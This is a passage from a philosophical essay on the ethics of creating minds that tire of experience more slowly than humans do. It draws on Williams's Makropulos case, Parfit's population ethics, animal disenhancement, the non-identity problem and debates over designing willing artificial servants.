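The commenter who contrasted *Mario Kart* players with *Final Fantasy* players also asked how the two groups should share resources. If a benevolent AI provided everyone's entertainment, the commenter thought, it would waste energy by giving *Final Fantasy 777* to people who would be happy with *Mario Kart 9*. But people who need increasingly complex games would use far more energy to enjoy themselves. The commenter, who was on the *Mario Kart* side, suggested splitting the resources in half, so that the other group could use up its share at an accelerating rate while the *Mario Kart* players made theirs last.

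Suppose two players divide 30 new games between them, and each can play only their own. One player tires as fast as the composer and gets 81 units from each game. The other tires as slowly as the composer's creation and gets 161.

| Division | Games for the fast-tiring player | Games for the slow-tiring player | Enjoyment of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 15 | 15 | 1,222 and 2,419 | 3,641 |
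| Nearly equal enjoyment | 20 | 10 | 1,629 and 1,613 | 3,242 |
| Greatest total | 0 | 30 | 0 and 4,838 | 4,838 |

Dividing the games to equalise enjoyment would give most of them to others, whereas dividing them to maximise total enjoyment would give them all to the slow-tiring player. The commenter's proposal falls between these and has the advantage that nobody has to measure enjoyment.

In practice the two groups may not compete so directly. Once someone has written *Final Fantasy 777*, any number of people can play it, so when more people share a taste for new games, much of the expense per person falls. Another reader suspected that *Mario Kart* lasts because people play it with friends, who are a very complex source of novelty. If so, some *Mario Kart* players tire no more slowly than anyone else and would soon be bored playing alone.

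### Replacing humans

On the total view, the reasoning for giving all 30 games to the slow-tiring player also applies to deciding whom to create. Suppose one unit of resources can support either a human life with a well-being of 80 or a slower-tiring life with a well-being of 88. With a thousand units, a world of humans would contain 80,000 units of well-being, an evenly mixed world 84,000, and a world of slower-tiring beings 88,000. The total is highest when there are no humans, and would be even if the slower-tiring lives were worth only 81. An individual usually gains less from a second unit of resources than from the first, but this does not change the result, because the designer can give the second unit to a new being.

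Shulman and Bostrom reach the same result for super-beneficiaries that already exist. They write that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans ought to give these beings everything and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they conflate two ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans: a single mind might benefit more than a human does, or many ordinary minds might together outweigh a human. A slower-tiring being could outweigh a human in the first way, but only if new experiences are scarce enough to give it an advantage.

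The total view does not necessarily require killing. Humans might instead have fewer children and leave the world to the new beings. Their grief at this would count against it, but the grief would end with the last humans, while the extra well-being could continue for as long as the new beings existed. A defender of the welfare view who dislikes this outcome needs a stronger reason than that grief to reject it.

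One option is to say that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people, a slogan that Shulman and Bostrom take from the philosopher Jan Narveson. On this view, nobody has a duty to create slower-tiring beings, and there is a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist. The strict version is hard to accept because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it gives people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight. This would protect someone whose life is worth 80 against a rival whose life is worth 88, but perhaps not against one whose life is worth 8,000.

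Another option is to respect people's rights as well as add up their well-being. Many moral views let people keep what they own, and forbid others to take it, even when someone else would benefit more from it. Such rights protect the humans who exist now, but do less to explain why there should be more humans after them.

Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. On the total view, almost nothing is lost by this, and they expect digital minds to create so much wealth that humans would still do very well. Slower-tiring beings would not create such wealth, and 0.01 per cent of what exists today would not feed humanity. But the smaller their advantage over humans, the less total welfare falls when humans get a larger share. If their lives are worth 88 and human lives 80, giving humans half of everything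 reduces the total by less than 5 per cent.

### Muzak and potatoes

The total view can also favour replacing good lives with much worse ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. On the total view, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a lifetime well-being of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while 801 billion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of 801 billion. Parfit later illustrated lives barely worth living by supposing that the only good things in them were potatoes and Muzak, the piped music of lifts and shops.

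Slower-tiring beings do not create the problem, since the same arithmetic applies to ordinary humans, but they might make Parfit's world easier to build. Humans who had nothing but Muzak and potatoes would soon be bored, and their boredom might make their lives not worth living. Beings that hardly tired of either could have lives that were barely worth living. A designer who wanted the greatest total welfare from limited resources might therefore find them attractive.

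Parfit also imagined choosing, within one life, between another century of extremely high quality and an endless existence of Muzak and potatoes. If repetitions count in full, the endless life eventually contains more total welfare. Many people would still choose the century, which suggests that they object to more than the number of people in the larger population.

Some defenders of the welfare view accept such conclusions. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay saw no reason not to become "orgasmium", matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Others can reject the total view, for example by holding that a new life makes the world better only if it exceeds some critical level. They can still hold that creating a slower-tiring being is at least as good as creating a human, because that claim compares only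 two lives and does not imply that enough poor lives could outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones.

Parfit himself suggested that losing the best things in life could make a change bad even if it brought a greater sum of benefits. On that view, a world that gave up Mozart for Muzak would get worse even if the total benefit rose. But the composer's creation still has the sonata, and stays with it longer than she does before turning to the lesser quartets.

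## The view that boredom registers something true about a life

On the welfare view, boredom is an unpleasant feeling that a designer could remove. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought boredom could also be a way of noticing that something is wrong. If he was right, a being that tires slowly might enjoy its life more because it misses what is wrong with it, as a listener with dull hearing might enjoy a concert more than everyone else because she misses the wrong notes.

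### Elina Makropulos

Williams (1973), in *The Makropulos Case*, argued that an endless human life would be meaningless. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her, and by the time of the play she is 342, having been 42 for three hundred years. She finds everything joyless and says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

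Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire to explain what Elina has lost. Conditional desires are for things a person wants only on the assumption that they will stay alive. For example, someone who wants to die may still want pain relief for as long as they live. Categorical desires, such as wanting to bring up a child or see the world, give a person a reason to stay alive. Elina has none left, because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her.

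Williams argued that Elina was not just unlucky, and *Immortal Curiosity* (Tanyi and Karlander 2013) sets out his argument as a dilemma. If an immortal woman's character stays the same, she will eventually have had all the experiences that her character makes worth having, and she will want nothing more. If her character keeps changing, she may always have new desires, but she has no reason now to look forward to satisfying them, because they have nothing to do with what she cares about now. The paper gives the example of Saul, who became Paul after his conversion on the road to Damascus. If Saul had doubted whether to go on living, Paul's religious life would not have given him a reason to.

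But people often change gradually, and someone might develop a very different character through steps that each make sense to her. In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman replies on Williams's behalf that each person can take only so many such steps. A woman may be free to learn Japanese or take up tennis without being able to care about either. If she chooses tennis only because she needs something to live for, she will feel alienated from it. She could therefore run out of things to live for even if there were always new things to do.

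Slower tiring might postpone this. If Elina used up her interests in three hundred years, a woman who used hers up half as fast would take six hundred. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, cite an estimate that people immune to ageing and disease would live for an average of 5,775 years before a fatal accident, so both women would probably run out of interests before they died. Neither would run out within a normal human lifespan. Williams's dilemma therefore gives the composer no reason against making her slower-tiring being if it will live about as long as she does, though his account of boredom itself might give her one.

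### Boredom as a kind of perception

Williams thinks an immortal man's boredom is more like a perception of how little his surroundings now engage him. If it were only an unpleasant side effect, he thinks, we could imagine it away. But taking away the man's boredom without giving him anything more absorbing to do would make him less aware of his circumstances without improving them.

*Should I Choose to Never Die?* points out that the poverty is in the person's relation to her surroundings, not in the surroundings. Elina could have many worthwhile things to do, and perhaps even recognize that they were worthwhile, but still be unable to engage with any of them. So when the sonata bores the composer, she may be noticing that she can no longer engage with it, rather than that it has a fault.

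Suppose someone offers Elina two drugs. The first stops her from feeling bored but gives her nothing to want, so she sings contentedly with no more reason to sing than before. The second makes her care about singing again. Williams's complaint applies to the first drug, which hides the problem, but not obviously to the second, which improves her relation to the world. He might worry that the second drug would give her a character that was no longer hers, but that worry would not count against creating a new being, which has no earlier character to lose.

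Lowering the creation's boredom threshold is like giving it the first drug, because by the 32nd performance the being hardly enjoys the sonata but doesn't notice that anything is missing. Slowing its rate of tiring is more like giving it the second drug, because the being still enjoys the sonata when the composer would not. If she gives it a finer standard of sameness, it hears differences between the two pianists that she ignores, and its hearing may then be better than hers.

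The comparison with dull hearing therefore fits the being with the lowered threshold best. But failing to notice a lack does not cause it, so this being's insensitivity matters mainly when its life does lack something. If its friends keep taking it to new concerts, it may never hear the sonata often enough for the lowered threshold to make a difference. Being unaware of what one's life lacks may also be bad in itself, but this seems a small flaw in an otherwise good life.

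### What boredom could get right or wrong

If boredom is like perception, it should be possible to be bored by mistake. Gorman's account explains how. When people are interested in something, they use their capacities to attend to it, remember it, judge it and decide what to do about it. A film gives a viewer a limited number of things to care about, and she can use them up. On the hundredth viewing the film is as good as ever, but she has no new way to engage with it. Her boredom is accurate if the film has nothing left to offer her, and mistaken if it still has something.

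This also gives Gorman an answer to the philosopher Timothy Chappell, who asked whether hearing the same opera twice counts as repetition. Chappell thought "yes" and "no" were equally good answers, because the answer depends on how one describes the performances. Gorman replies that, for Williams's argument, a performance is a repetition for a particular listener if it offers her only things she has already used up.

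Gorman also distinguishes being bored with one thing from being bored with everything, and fleeting boredom from insurmountable boredom. Someone who watches four episodes of a television series in a row may get bored with it but enjoy it again later. Someone who has collected coins for years may lose interest for good. Elina is permanently bored with everything, and on Williams's account she is right that nothing is left for her.

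A person can also have nothing to live for without being bored. Gorman describes a Sleeping Beauty who sleeps forever, with no memory of being awake and no categorical desires. It would be strange to call her bored. Boredom and the lack it is supposed to detect therefore do not always occur together. This has to be true if a designer could make a being that cannot detect what its life lacks.

But Gorman's account makes it harder to object to the composer's creation. Gorman thinks fleeting boredom is often mistaken. When people repeatedly engage with something in the same way, they stop seeing other ways to engage with it. After a break, they find it had more to offer. The composer's boredom after 16 performances is probably of this kind. If she comes back to the sonata next month and hears something new in it, she was wrong to think she had exhausted it, and her creation may have been right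 to keep listening.

Since the being is otherwise like her, the sonata presumably has the same amount to offer both of them. Her boredom is more accurate if the sonata has nothing left to offer soon after the 16th performance, and her creation's is more accurate if that point comes nearer the 32nd. Williams gives no reason to think it comes early.

One could object that the two listeners do not have the same capacities, because being able to care about the 30th performance is itself a capacity, and only the being has it. But then there is still something in the sonata for the being when there is nothing left in it for the composer, so each of them gets bored at the right time, and the being isn't failing to notice anything.

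Patience can also be misleading. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish Elina's condition, which they call content-boredom, from motivation-boredom, in which a person still has projects she cares about but can't find the energy to pursue them. A being with motivation-boredom might sit through the sonata 32 times because it couldn't bring itself to change the record. An observer who only counted performances could mistake this bored being, whose life is going badly, for one that tires more slowly.

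### Pleasures that may never run out

The philosopher John Martin Fischer rejects Williams's claim that everyone would eventually run out of reasons to live. He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which people do not want to keep repeating, from repeatable ones, such as good food, music and sex. He thinks repeatable pleasures could give a person a reason to live forever if she spaces them out and varies them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Fischer does not claim that such pleasures are all that matters in a life.

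If he is right, a being that doesn't tire of something has not necessarily failed to notice a lack. People are already slow to tire of water, and nobody thinks they have overlooked how much one glass is like another. Perhaps the composer's creation enjoys the sonata in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect, because thirst returns and makes water welcome again, whereas the composer's creation listens to the sonata repeatedly without needing to miss it first.

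Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also doubt that people would run out of projects. New diseases keep appearing, so doctors may always have something to cure. Writers will keep producing novels, so someone who set out to read every interesting one would have more to read by the time she finished. They suspect that Williams and others picture life as a library with a large but finite number of books.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think the picture also makes art seem too much like a source of information. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines an immortal who has seen billions of great works of art, has got what there is to get out of them, and asks whether there is anything new. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that nobody would talk about friends this way. People mostly value friendships for something other than information, and the same may be true of hearing a sonata.

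Gorman defends the library by arguing that boredom responds to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure, so repeatable pleasures cannot prevent boredom just by being pleasant. Suppose the composer's creation still enjoys the 30th performance but finds nothing in it to think about. Gorman would presumably say that the sonata no longer holds anything of interest and that the being ought to be bored with it. Fischer could say that the being has found a good repeatable pleasure. They would disagree even if they knew exactly how much the being enjoyed each performance, because they disagree about what makes an experience worth having again.

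Gorman thinks that only some pursuits run out. A painter who wants to paint her best picture yet can succeed and then want to do it again, and each picture gives her something new to work on. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will always find new people to help. But a musician who wants to master every instrument, and who invents new ones when she runs out, may find that a trumpet with a slightly longer bell is too much like the last trumpet to be worth learning.

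Tanyi and Karlander think Williams overlooked curiosity, which they regard as a basic feature of human life. An immortal who was curious enough could keep the same character and still find new things to want, and so could a being who tires of experience more slowly than humans.

In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) question the link between repetition and the boredom that ruins Elina's life. They distinguish habitual boredom from situational boredom. Drawing on psychological research into how boredom arises, they argue that Williams has not shown it to be inevitable even for an immortal whose categorical desires never change. A person can be bored by a particular sonata without being bored by life in general. If so, the composer has changed how easily one situation bores her creation, which may reveal little about whether its life as a whole is poor.

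### Feeling interested and living an interesting life

A defender of Williams could give up the claim that human boredom is a reliable guide but still hold that some lives are less interesting than others, whatever the people living them feel. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes between feeling interested and having a life that is objectively interesting. So a designer who makes a being that is never bored may still not have given it an interesting life.

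This shifts the question from whether the being's boredom is accurate to whether its life is dull. The composer's creation might hear the sonata 32 times in one week and spend the rest of the year exploring caves. Its life would be more interesting than that of a human who got bored after 16 performances and spent the year looking for something to watch on television. How easily a being gets bored is only one of many things that affect how interesting its life is.

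An objectively dull life may also be good in other ways. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about a world in which machines can do almost everything better than people can. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) writes that Bostrom is optimistic about such a world partly because its inhabitants could have intense experiences of beauty, which might make up for a lack of meaning. Machines could also set them challenges that fully engaged their abilities.

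Bostrom also suggests that their lives could be meaningful. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards what is good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts were entirely redundant could not meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough for them to love and appreciate the good things around them. If it is enough, the composer's creation may have a meaningful life even though its listening produces nothing, and it can go on appreciating the sonata after the composer has stopped.

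Hammerton complains that Bostrom does not explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so a reader cannot tell whether the pleasures of this world make up for what it lacks. The composer faces the same difficulty if her creation enjoys its life more than she enjoys hers, but its life is slightly less interesting. Without a way to weigh enjoyment against how interesting a life is, she can't say which life is better, so she can't say that making the being was worse than making another human.

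Accurate boredom could also be a burden. Hammerton describes Bostrom's discussion of machines that edit people's brains to give them knowledge and skills without study. Suppose such a machine taught the composer everything there was to notice about the sonata before she had heard it. If boredom should begin when there is nothing new left to take an interest in, the first performance ought to bore her. She might reasonably prefer to be less perceptive and enjoy it.

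### Is the human rate of tiring the accurate one?

People differ greatly in how easily they get bored. The philosopher Connie Rosati, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, observes that some people find almost everything interesting and others are content with very little. She concludes that whether a much longer life would go badly depends on the person's character and circumstances. Gorman largely agrees, accepting that some people might live forever without falling into Elina's condition. But Gorman adds that nobody has good reason to believe they are one of those people, since they could find out only by living far longer than humans do.

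Philosophers seem to differ in how readily they tire of experience. Gorman mentions that Larry Temkin expected to find immortality tedious, but reported that Frances Kamm never tired of art museums and that Derek Parfit never tired of hearing *The Marriage of Figaro*. It would be odd to conclude that Parfit missed something about Mozart, since he may have noticed more than the people who got bored.

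In *Immortality and Meaning*, Burley (2009) argues that neither side in the dispute with Chappell has firm grounds for its claims. In a note, Burley quotes Wittgenstein's remark that there is some truth in the idea that a person's philosophy is a matter of temperament. That seems especially likely here, since philosophers who get bored easily may find Elina's fate inevitable, while others may think she could have found new interests.

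Jon W. Thompson argued in 2018 that the human disposition to boredom is radically contingent, meaning that we could easily have had a very different one. This does not by itself show that human boredom is inaccurate. Human eyesight could also have been different, yet it is fairly reliable. But people can check their eyesight by touching or measuring things, and it is much harder to check whether one is right to be bored.

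The best check on boredom may be to go back to something boring and see whether it has more to offer. Humans who do this often find that it does, which suggests that they tend to get bored too early. Williams accepted that boredom, like its absence, can come from not noticing or appreciating enough. He therefore leaves open whether a being that gets bored less than humans do is missing something or has seen something they missed.

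A third listener might tire of the sonata after eight performances. She could say that the composer sits through another eight without realizing that she has already had all there is to have, just as the composer says of her creation. If the third listener's rate of tiring is the accurate one, the composer is insensitive too, and so are most humans. A rule against creating beings that are insensitive to what their lives lack would then forbid people to have children.

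A defender of the view could avoid this by allowing some insensitivity, but would then have to explain why the human amount is acceptable and slightly more is not. They could instead say that each being's boredom should match its own capacities. That standard does not favour humans. Under it, a designer would act wrongly if she left her creation able to enjoy other music but made it so slow to get bored that it never looked for any, but not if it kept listening to the sonata because it could still hear something new.

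## The objection to fitting a being to a dull life, and the reply that nobody is harmed

The composer wants nothing from her creation. Suppose instead that an employer has a tedious job to fill, and makes a mind that tires of experience slowly so that the work won't bother it. Many people would object, even if this mind enjoyed its life as much as the composer's creation did. They think it is wrong to fit a being to a dull life, especially for the maker's own convenience, when the maker could have given it something better to do. The most detailed philosophical debate about this objection concerns farm animals.

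### The blind chicken problem

Hens in crowded cages peck and sometimes cannibalize one another. Blind hens seem to cope better there, so a farmer who cared about suffering might have a reason to breed them. Most people feel sure that this would be wrong, but in 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson found surprisingly little reason to object in the main theories of how to treat animals. He called this the blind chicken problem, and he used the word "disenhancement" for removing an animal's capacities so that it suffers less in its surroundings.

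Another philosopher, Bernard Rollin, had already defended some changes of this kind. He thought people should not frustrate an animal's nature but could change it. For example, a hen that longs to build a nest suffers in a bare cage, so creating hens without that longing might prevent the suffering. Valerie Racine's commentary on *Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement* describes his "Principle of Welfare Conservation", under which a change is acceptable if it does not make the new animals more likely to suffer or otherwise lose welfare.

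The composer's creation gets bored less than she does, so it does not suffer more. It is worse off in some other way only if new music is good for a listener who does not miss it. Yudkowsky and defenders of the welfare view disagree about that, so the composer cannot use Rollin's principle to choose what to do until she has decided who is right.

*Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* discusses Adam Shriver's proposal to replace farm animals with genetically engineered ones that do not mind pain. Experimenters have produced mice that apparently still feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. Shriver's animals could still be injured, just as the being made to bore less easily could still spend its life on something it hardly enjoys.

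Some critics of disenhancement say that it violates the integrity of the species or the dignity of the animal. A blind hen lacks something that hens normally have. But the composer's creation may be the first of its kind, in which case there is no normal rate of tiring for its species. The critics would have to say that it ought to resemble humans, the same assumption that caused problems earlier for a range centred on the human median.

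Thompson tentatively suggested that the fault might lie in the arrogance, coldness or greed of the people who would do such a thing. The philosopher Clare Palmer was not convinced, because farmers have always bred animals selectively, and few people think this alone makes them vicious. She added that a researcher who wanted to reduce suffering could work with humility and compassion.

Adam Henschke tried to support the charge by looking at who would pay for the research. He argued that a company that makes its money from caged animals would want to raise its profits and quieten its critics, and that anyone who worked on the project would do so for the same reasons. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* accepts this account of the company but not of its employees. The company's interests limit which projects a scientist can choose from, but she may choose this one because she wants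 hens to suffer less.

Henschke also thought that anyone who cared about suffering could do more good by ending industrial farming or paying for clean water. The reply is that the scientist can change the hen but cannot change its cage or end industrial farming. This excuses her better than it excuses the company, which could change either the hen or the cage. An employer who designs both a worker and its job is in the company's position, so it cannot defend making the worker patient by saying that the job was bound to be dull.

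### Compared with what?

Thompson thought that caged hens were better off blind than they might have been with sight. Palmer replied that this could not be true of any particular hen if the breeder chose blindness before the hen existed. Without that choice, a different hen would have existed in her place. Blindness therefore neither harmed nor benefited the blind hen.

This is a case of the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying who is harmed by the creation of a flawed life when the being who lives it would otherwise never have existed. Parfit made the problem famous in *Reasons and Persons*. In a common example, a woman has a short illness, and any child she conceives now will probably have a serious disability but still have a life worth living. If she waits three months, she can expect to have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But if she conceives now, her child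 cannot complain that waiting would have been better for it, because a different child would have been born. Palmer, in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, raises the same difficulty about pedigree dogs with unavoidable health problems.

A defender of the composer can use the problem to argue as follows.

1. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If the composer had not made this being as she did, it would never have existed.
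3. Its life is worth living, so it is not worse off than if it had never existed.
4. Nobody else is worse off either.
5. So the composer did nothing wrong.

Some philosophers would defend the third step differently, by denying that anyone can compare a person's existence with their never having existed. Either way, the composer can claim only that her creation has a good life. She cannot claim to have done it a kindness by sparing it from boredom, because a being that got bored sooner would have been a different being.

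Appealing to rights does not obviously help the objector. Some philosophers think parents should leave their children an "open future", with a reasonable range of lives to choose from. Palmer points out that when a breeder chooses an animal's genes, there is not yet an animal whose future the breeder could close off. Once the animal exists, it may have a right not to spend its life in a cage, but then the wrong lies in caging it rather than in choosing its genes.

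By her argument, whether anyone is harmed depends largely on timing. A farmer who fed hens a chemical that blinded the embryos they were already carrying could harm or benefit particular chickens, though most people would see little moral difference between this and breeding blind hens. Likewise, the composer's creation could have a complaint against her if she switched it on and then slowed its rate of tiring, but not if she chose the rate beforehand.

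One can also doubt that a being's rate of tiring determines which being it is. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, says that an artificial mind designed to serve would differ so much from one with its own aims that they would presumably be two different minds. That is less plausible when the designer only changes *r* from 0.9 to 0.95. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, considers a robot body that could be programmed either to sculpt or to do laundry. He denies that the body is the person, since otherwise taking it apart before it was programmed would harm someone. But even someone who identifies the person with the program can still wonder whether two programs that differ in a single number would produce the same person.

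If they would, the second step fails. The being the composer created could have tired faster, and one can ask whether that would have been better for it. The objector would still need to find a loss large enough to outweigh its longer enjoyment of the sonata, and a small change seems unlikely to cause a large loss.

### Objections that do not need anyone to be worse off

Bales rejects the first step of the argument. Breaking a promise can be wrong even when nobody ends up worse off. It can also be wrong for a husband to switch his wife's restaurant order to a healthier dish while she is away from the table, even if the switch does her no harm. These examples show that the first step is false as a general rule. But the husband overrode a choice his wife had already made, while the composer's creation had made no choice for the composer to override.

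Bales therefore turns to a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple who would not otherwise have children decide to have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Bales thinks this is wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. To explain why, he draws on Doran Smolkin's view that creating someone can wrong them if their life will lack some of the central goods needed for flourishing. Autonomy, or governing one's own life, is one of those goods. On this account, the child has a complaint even though it is no worse off than if it had never been created.

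Getting bored after 16 performances instead of 32 hardly seems to be one of the central goods. Discovering new things might be, and a being that tired so slowly that it never discovered anything new might have the same sort of complaint as the child. The composer's creation has no such complaint, because it eventually gets bored with the sonata and looks for something else.

Another option is to compare the outcomes instead of looking for someone with a complaint. On the total view, the woman should wait because a healthy child would probably have more well-being, even though it would be a different child. But this reasoning supports the objection to patient workers only if their lives contain less well-being. If the cages cannot change and blind hens suffer less in them, comparing outcomes favours the blind hens.

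Petersen also distinguishes creating a worse life instead of a better one from creating it in addition to the better one. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make a person to almost any specification. One button makes a person who loves sculpting, and another makes one who loves laundry. If the sculptor's life would be better, it may be wrong to press the laundry button instead of the sculptor button, but Petersen doubts that it is wrong to press both. If adding a good but imperfect life were wrong, people would have to stop having children as soon as the machine could make someone happier.

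### People who love laundry

Petersen has defended designing people to serve since *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). He thinks robots might one day be people in every sense that matters morally, and that it might still be permissible to design them to enjoy work humans find tedious or disgusting. Evolution made humans enjoy sugar and dislike the smell of sewage. A different sort of person could enjoy running a sewage works, or the look and smell of clean laundry.

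He asks the reader to imagine that natural selection eventually produces humans with unusual tastes, and that the Person-o-Matic makes an exact copy of one of them. He thinks it would be odd to say that the evolved human is free but the copy is not, since they are otherwise identical. He also thinks employers would not be treating the laundry-lover as a mere means, because it would be pursuing its own ends at the same time.

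Petersen considers the objection that a life of laundry would be unfulfilling. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are higher than others, and that people who have experienced both kinds will prefer the higher ones. Petersen replies that a being who loved laundry enough might try Shakespeare and still prefer laundry, or might enjoy both. Humans who indulge only in lower pleasures often get bored and look for higher ones, and the laundry-lover might likewise wash clothes until it had had enough, then listen to Mahler for a while.

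If boredom would lead the laundry-lover to start listening to Mahler, an employer who makes it tire more slowly also makes it start later. Curiosity could lead it to Mahler instead, but an employer who only wants the laundry done has no reason to make it curious.

Petersen does set limits. He thinks it would be wrong to make the laundry-lover continue if it reasoned its way out of wanting to do laundry. If everybody else took up nudism, he thinks its makers would owe it dirty clothes to wash, even though nobody needed them clean. He also mentions Douglas Adams's intelligent lifts, which get frustrated with going up and down, try going sideways, and end up sulking in basements. He admits that his conclusion sometimes seems fishy to him, but he gives the feeling little weight because people's instincts about those unlike themselves have so often been wrong.

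Bartek Chomanski thinks the fault lies in the maker, who has the vice of manipulativeness. *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (2023) compares the maker with a professor who wants an intellectual heir, and who steers a trusting student towards a doctorate by not mentioning other careers that would suit her equally well. The professor has acted badly, but Chomanski thinks it would be absurd to lock him up. Chomanski concludes that the law should generally not forbid making willing servants either, except perhaps extremely servile ones.

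Chomanski also imagines the professor slipping the student a mind-control pill. He thinks this is much worse, because it overrides capacities that she developed without him. He denies that designing a servant is like this, because the servant has no earlier capacities to override. The design is therefore less bad than drugging someone, but the maker can still be manipulative, just as the professor was when he only gave bad advice.

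In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry mainly about an artificial mind with human-level abilities that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its creators' benefit. They think such a mind would lack self-respect, and they want designers to leave it free to explore values other than those the designers might impose. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), they suggest that people would probably owe more to such minds than to human strangers, because people would have created them.

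Someone can listen to the same sonata 32 times without lacking self-respect. Freedom to explore is more relevant than self-respect, because a mind may be free to look for other interests and never think of doing so. Petersen's laundry-lover can reconsider its desires, but it might need some boredom to give it a reason to.

Bales makes the objection harder to avoid by describing servants who are happy, are not forced to serve, never have to do anything wrong, and may leave whenever they like. They never leave, because they want only to serve. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy.

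One reason is that the servants' desires depend entirely on other people's. Such a servant wants to vacuum only because somebody wants a clean room. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. The servant is even more deferential than the wife, who presumably has some wishes of her own. This reason does not apply to a mind that loves vacuuming for its own sake, or to the composer's creation, which would want to hear the sonata even if nobody wanted it to listen.

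Bales's other reason is that the maker chose the servant's desires to suit herself, which he thinks shows a lack of respect for its agency. He tells Alfred Mele's story of Beth, a contented but easy-going student whose dean hypnotizes her into becoming as industrious as her classmate Ann. Beth's mind is now much like Ann's, but Beth seems less autonomous because of how she acquired it. If the way a mind was formed can affect its autonomy, Petersen's exact copy may be less free than the evolved human after all.

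But Beth had another character before the dean interfered, and the servant did not. Bales thinks that a maker can fail to respect a being by deciding that its whole life will center on her wishes, even if the being loses no earlier character. Petersen would reply that evolution also gave humans desires they never chose. Bales agrees that this does not make humans less autonomous, because evolution is not an agent and cannot disrespect anyone. They disagree about whether disrespect at the beginning of a life can make the person who lives it less free, and neither has a case that settles the question.

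Bales does not object to every designed desire. Breeders gave labradors a love of fetching partly because it was useful to hunters, but labradors want many other things and often keep fetching after their owners want to stop. He also suspects that a maker can choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy if she has its flourishing in mind and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish.

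### Forty years of sorting documents

Suppose an archive makes a mind to sort its documents for forty years. The work gives the mind 10 units of enjoyment in the first year. If the mind tires at a human rate, its enjoyment falls by 10 per cent a year; if it tires slowly, by 5 per cent. It is bored whenever the work gives it less than 2 units a year. A job restoring maps elsewhere would give it a steady 5 units a year. If the mind can leave, it does so as soon as it would enjoy the maps more.

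| Rate of tiring | Can it leave? | Years bored | Enjoyment over forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 24 | 99 |
| Human | Yes | 0 | 217 |
| Slow | No | 8 | 174 |
| Slow | Yes | 0 | 232 |

If the archive keeps its door locked, a mind that tires slowly has a much better life there than one that tires at a human rate. But it still loses 58 units because the door is locked. It would enjoy the maps more from the 15th year onwards but does not get bored until the 33rd, so for 18 years it is missing out without being bored. If an inspector asked it in the 25th year whether it was bored, it would say it was fine.

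If the door is open and somebody has told the mind about the maps, it leaves for them after 14 years. The archive then has to find another sorter, which it could avoid by making the mind tire even more slowly. If the mind's enjoyment fell by only 1.7 per cent a year, sorting would still give it more than 5 units in the 40th year, and it would stay to the end even with the door open.

This last mind would get about 292 units of enjoyment, more than any of the others, so on the welfare view the archive has done well. Bales could say that the archive still confines its worker, but through the design of its mind instead of a locked door. The comparison is fair if the archive chose 1.7 per cent in order to keep its worker. It seems less fair if the mind simply likes sorting better than maps, since people who stay for forty years in a job they love are not usually being confined.

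One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a new job that the mind would enjoy more than sorting, such as cataloguing birdsong at 12 units a year. A mind that only tired slowly would take the new job, but Bales's servant, which wants only to serve, would stay where it was, however quickly or slowly it tired.

Some objections remain even without slow tiring. Locking up a mind that tires at a human rate is still wrong, and worse, because it spends 24 years bored instead of eight. A servant that got bored quickly but lived entirely for its master's wishes would still lack independence, and its maker could still have manipulated it. Confinement and control explain these objections, which do not apply to a slower-tiring being that is free to leave and has interests of its own.

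The composer already faced most of the objections that apply to slow tiring itself. The being's life may contain too little discovery, the being may fail to notice what it lacks, or the composer could have made a better life instead. The debate about animals adds a concern with species integrity, which is hard to apply to a new kind of mind. Slow tiring also matters indirectly to the objections about control, because it makes a mind easier to keep.

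### Useful to whom?

The commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought it would be bad to make a creature outside the acceptable range of boredom unless it was useful for something. Chomanski and Bales are more likely to find a being's usefulness to its maker suspicious than reassuring. If the archive's mind falls outside the range, the commenter would treat the sorted documents as a reason in favour of making it, whereas Bales would ask whether the archive had shaped the mind's desires just to get the documents sorted.

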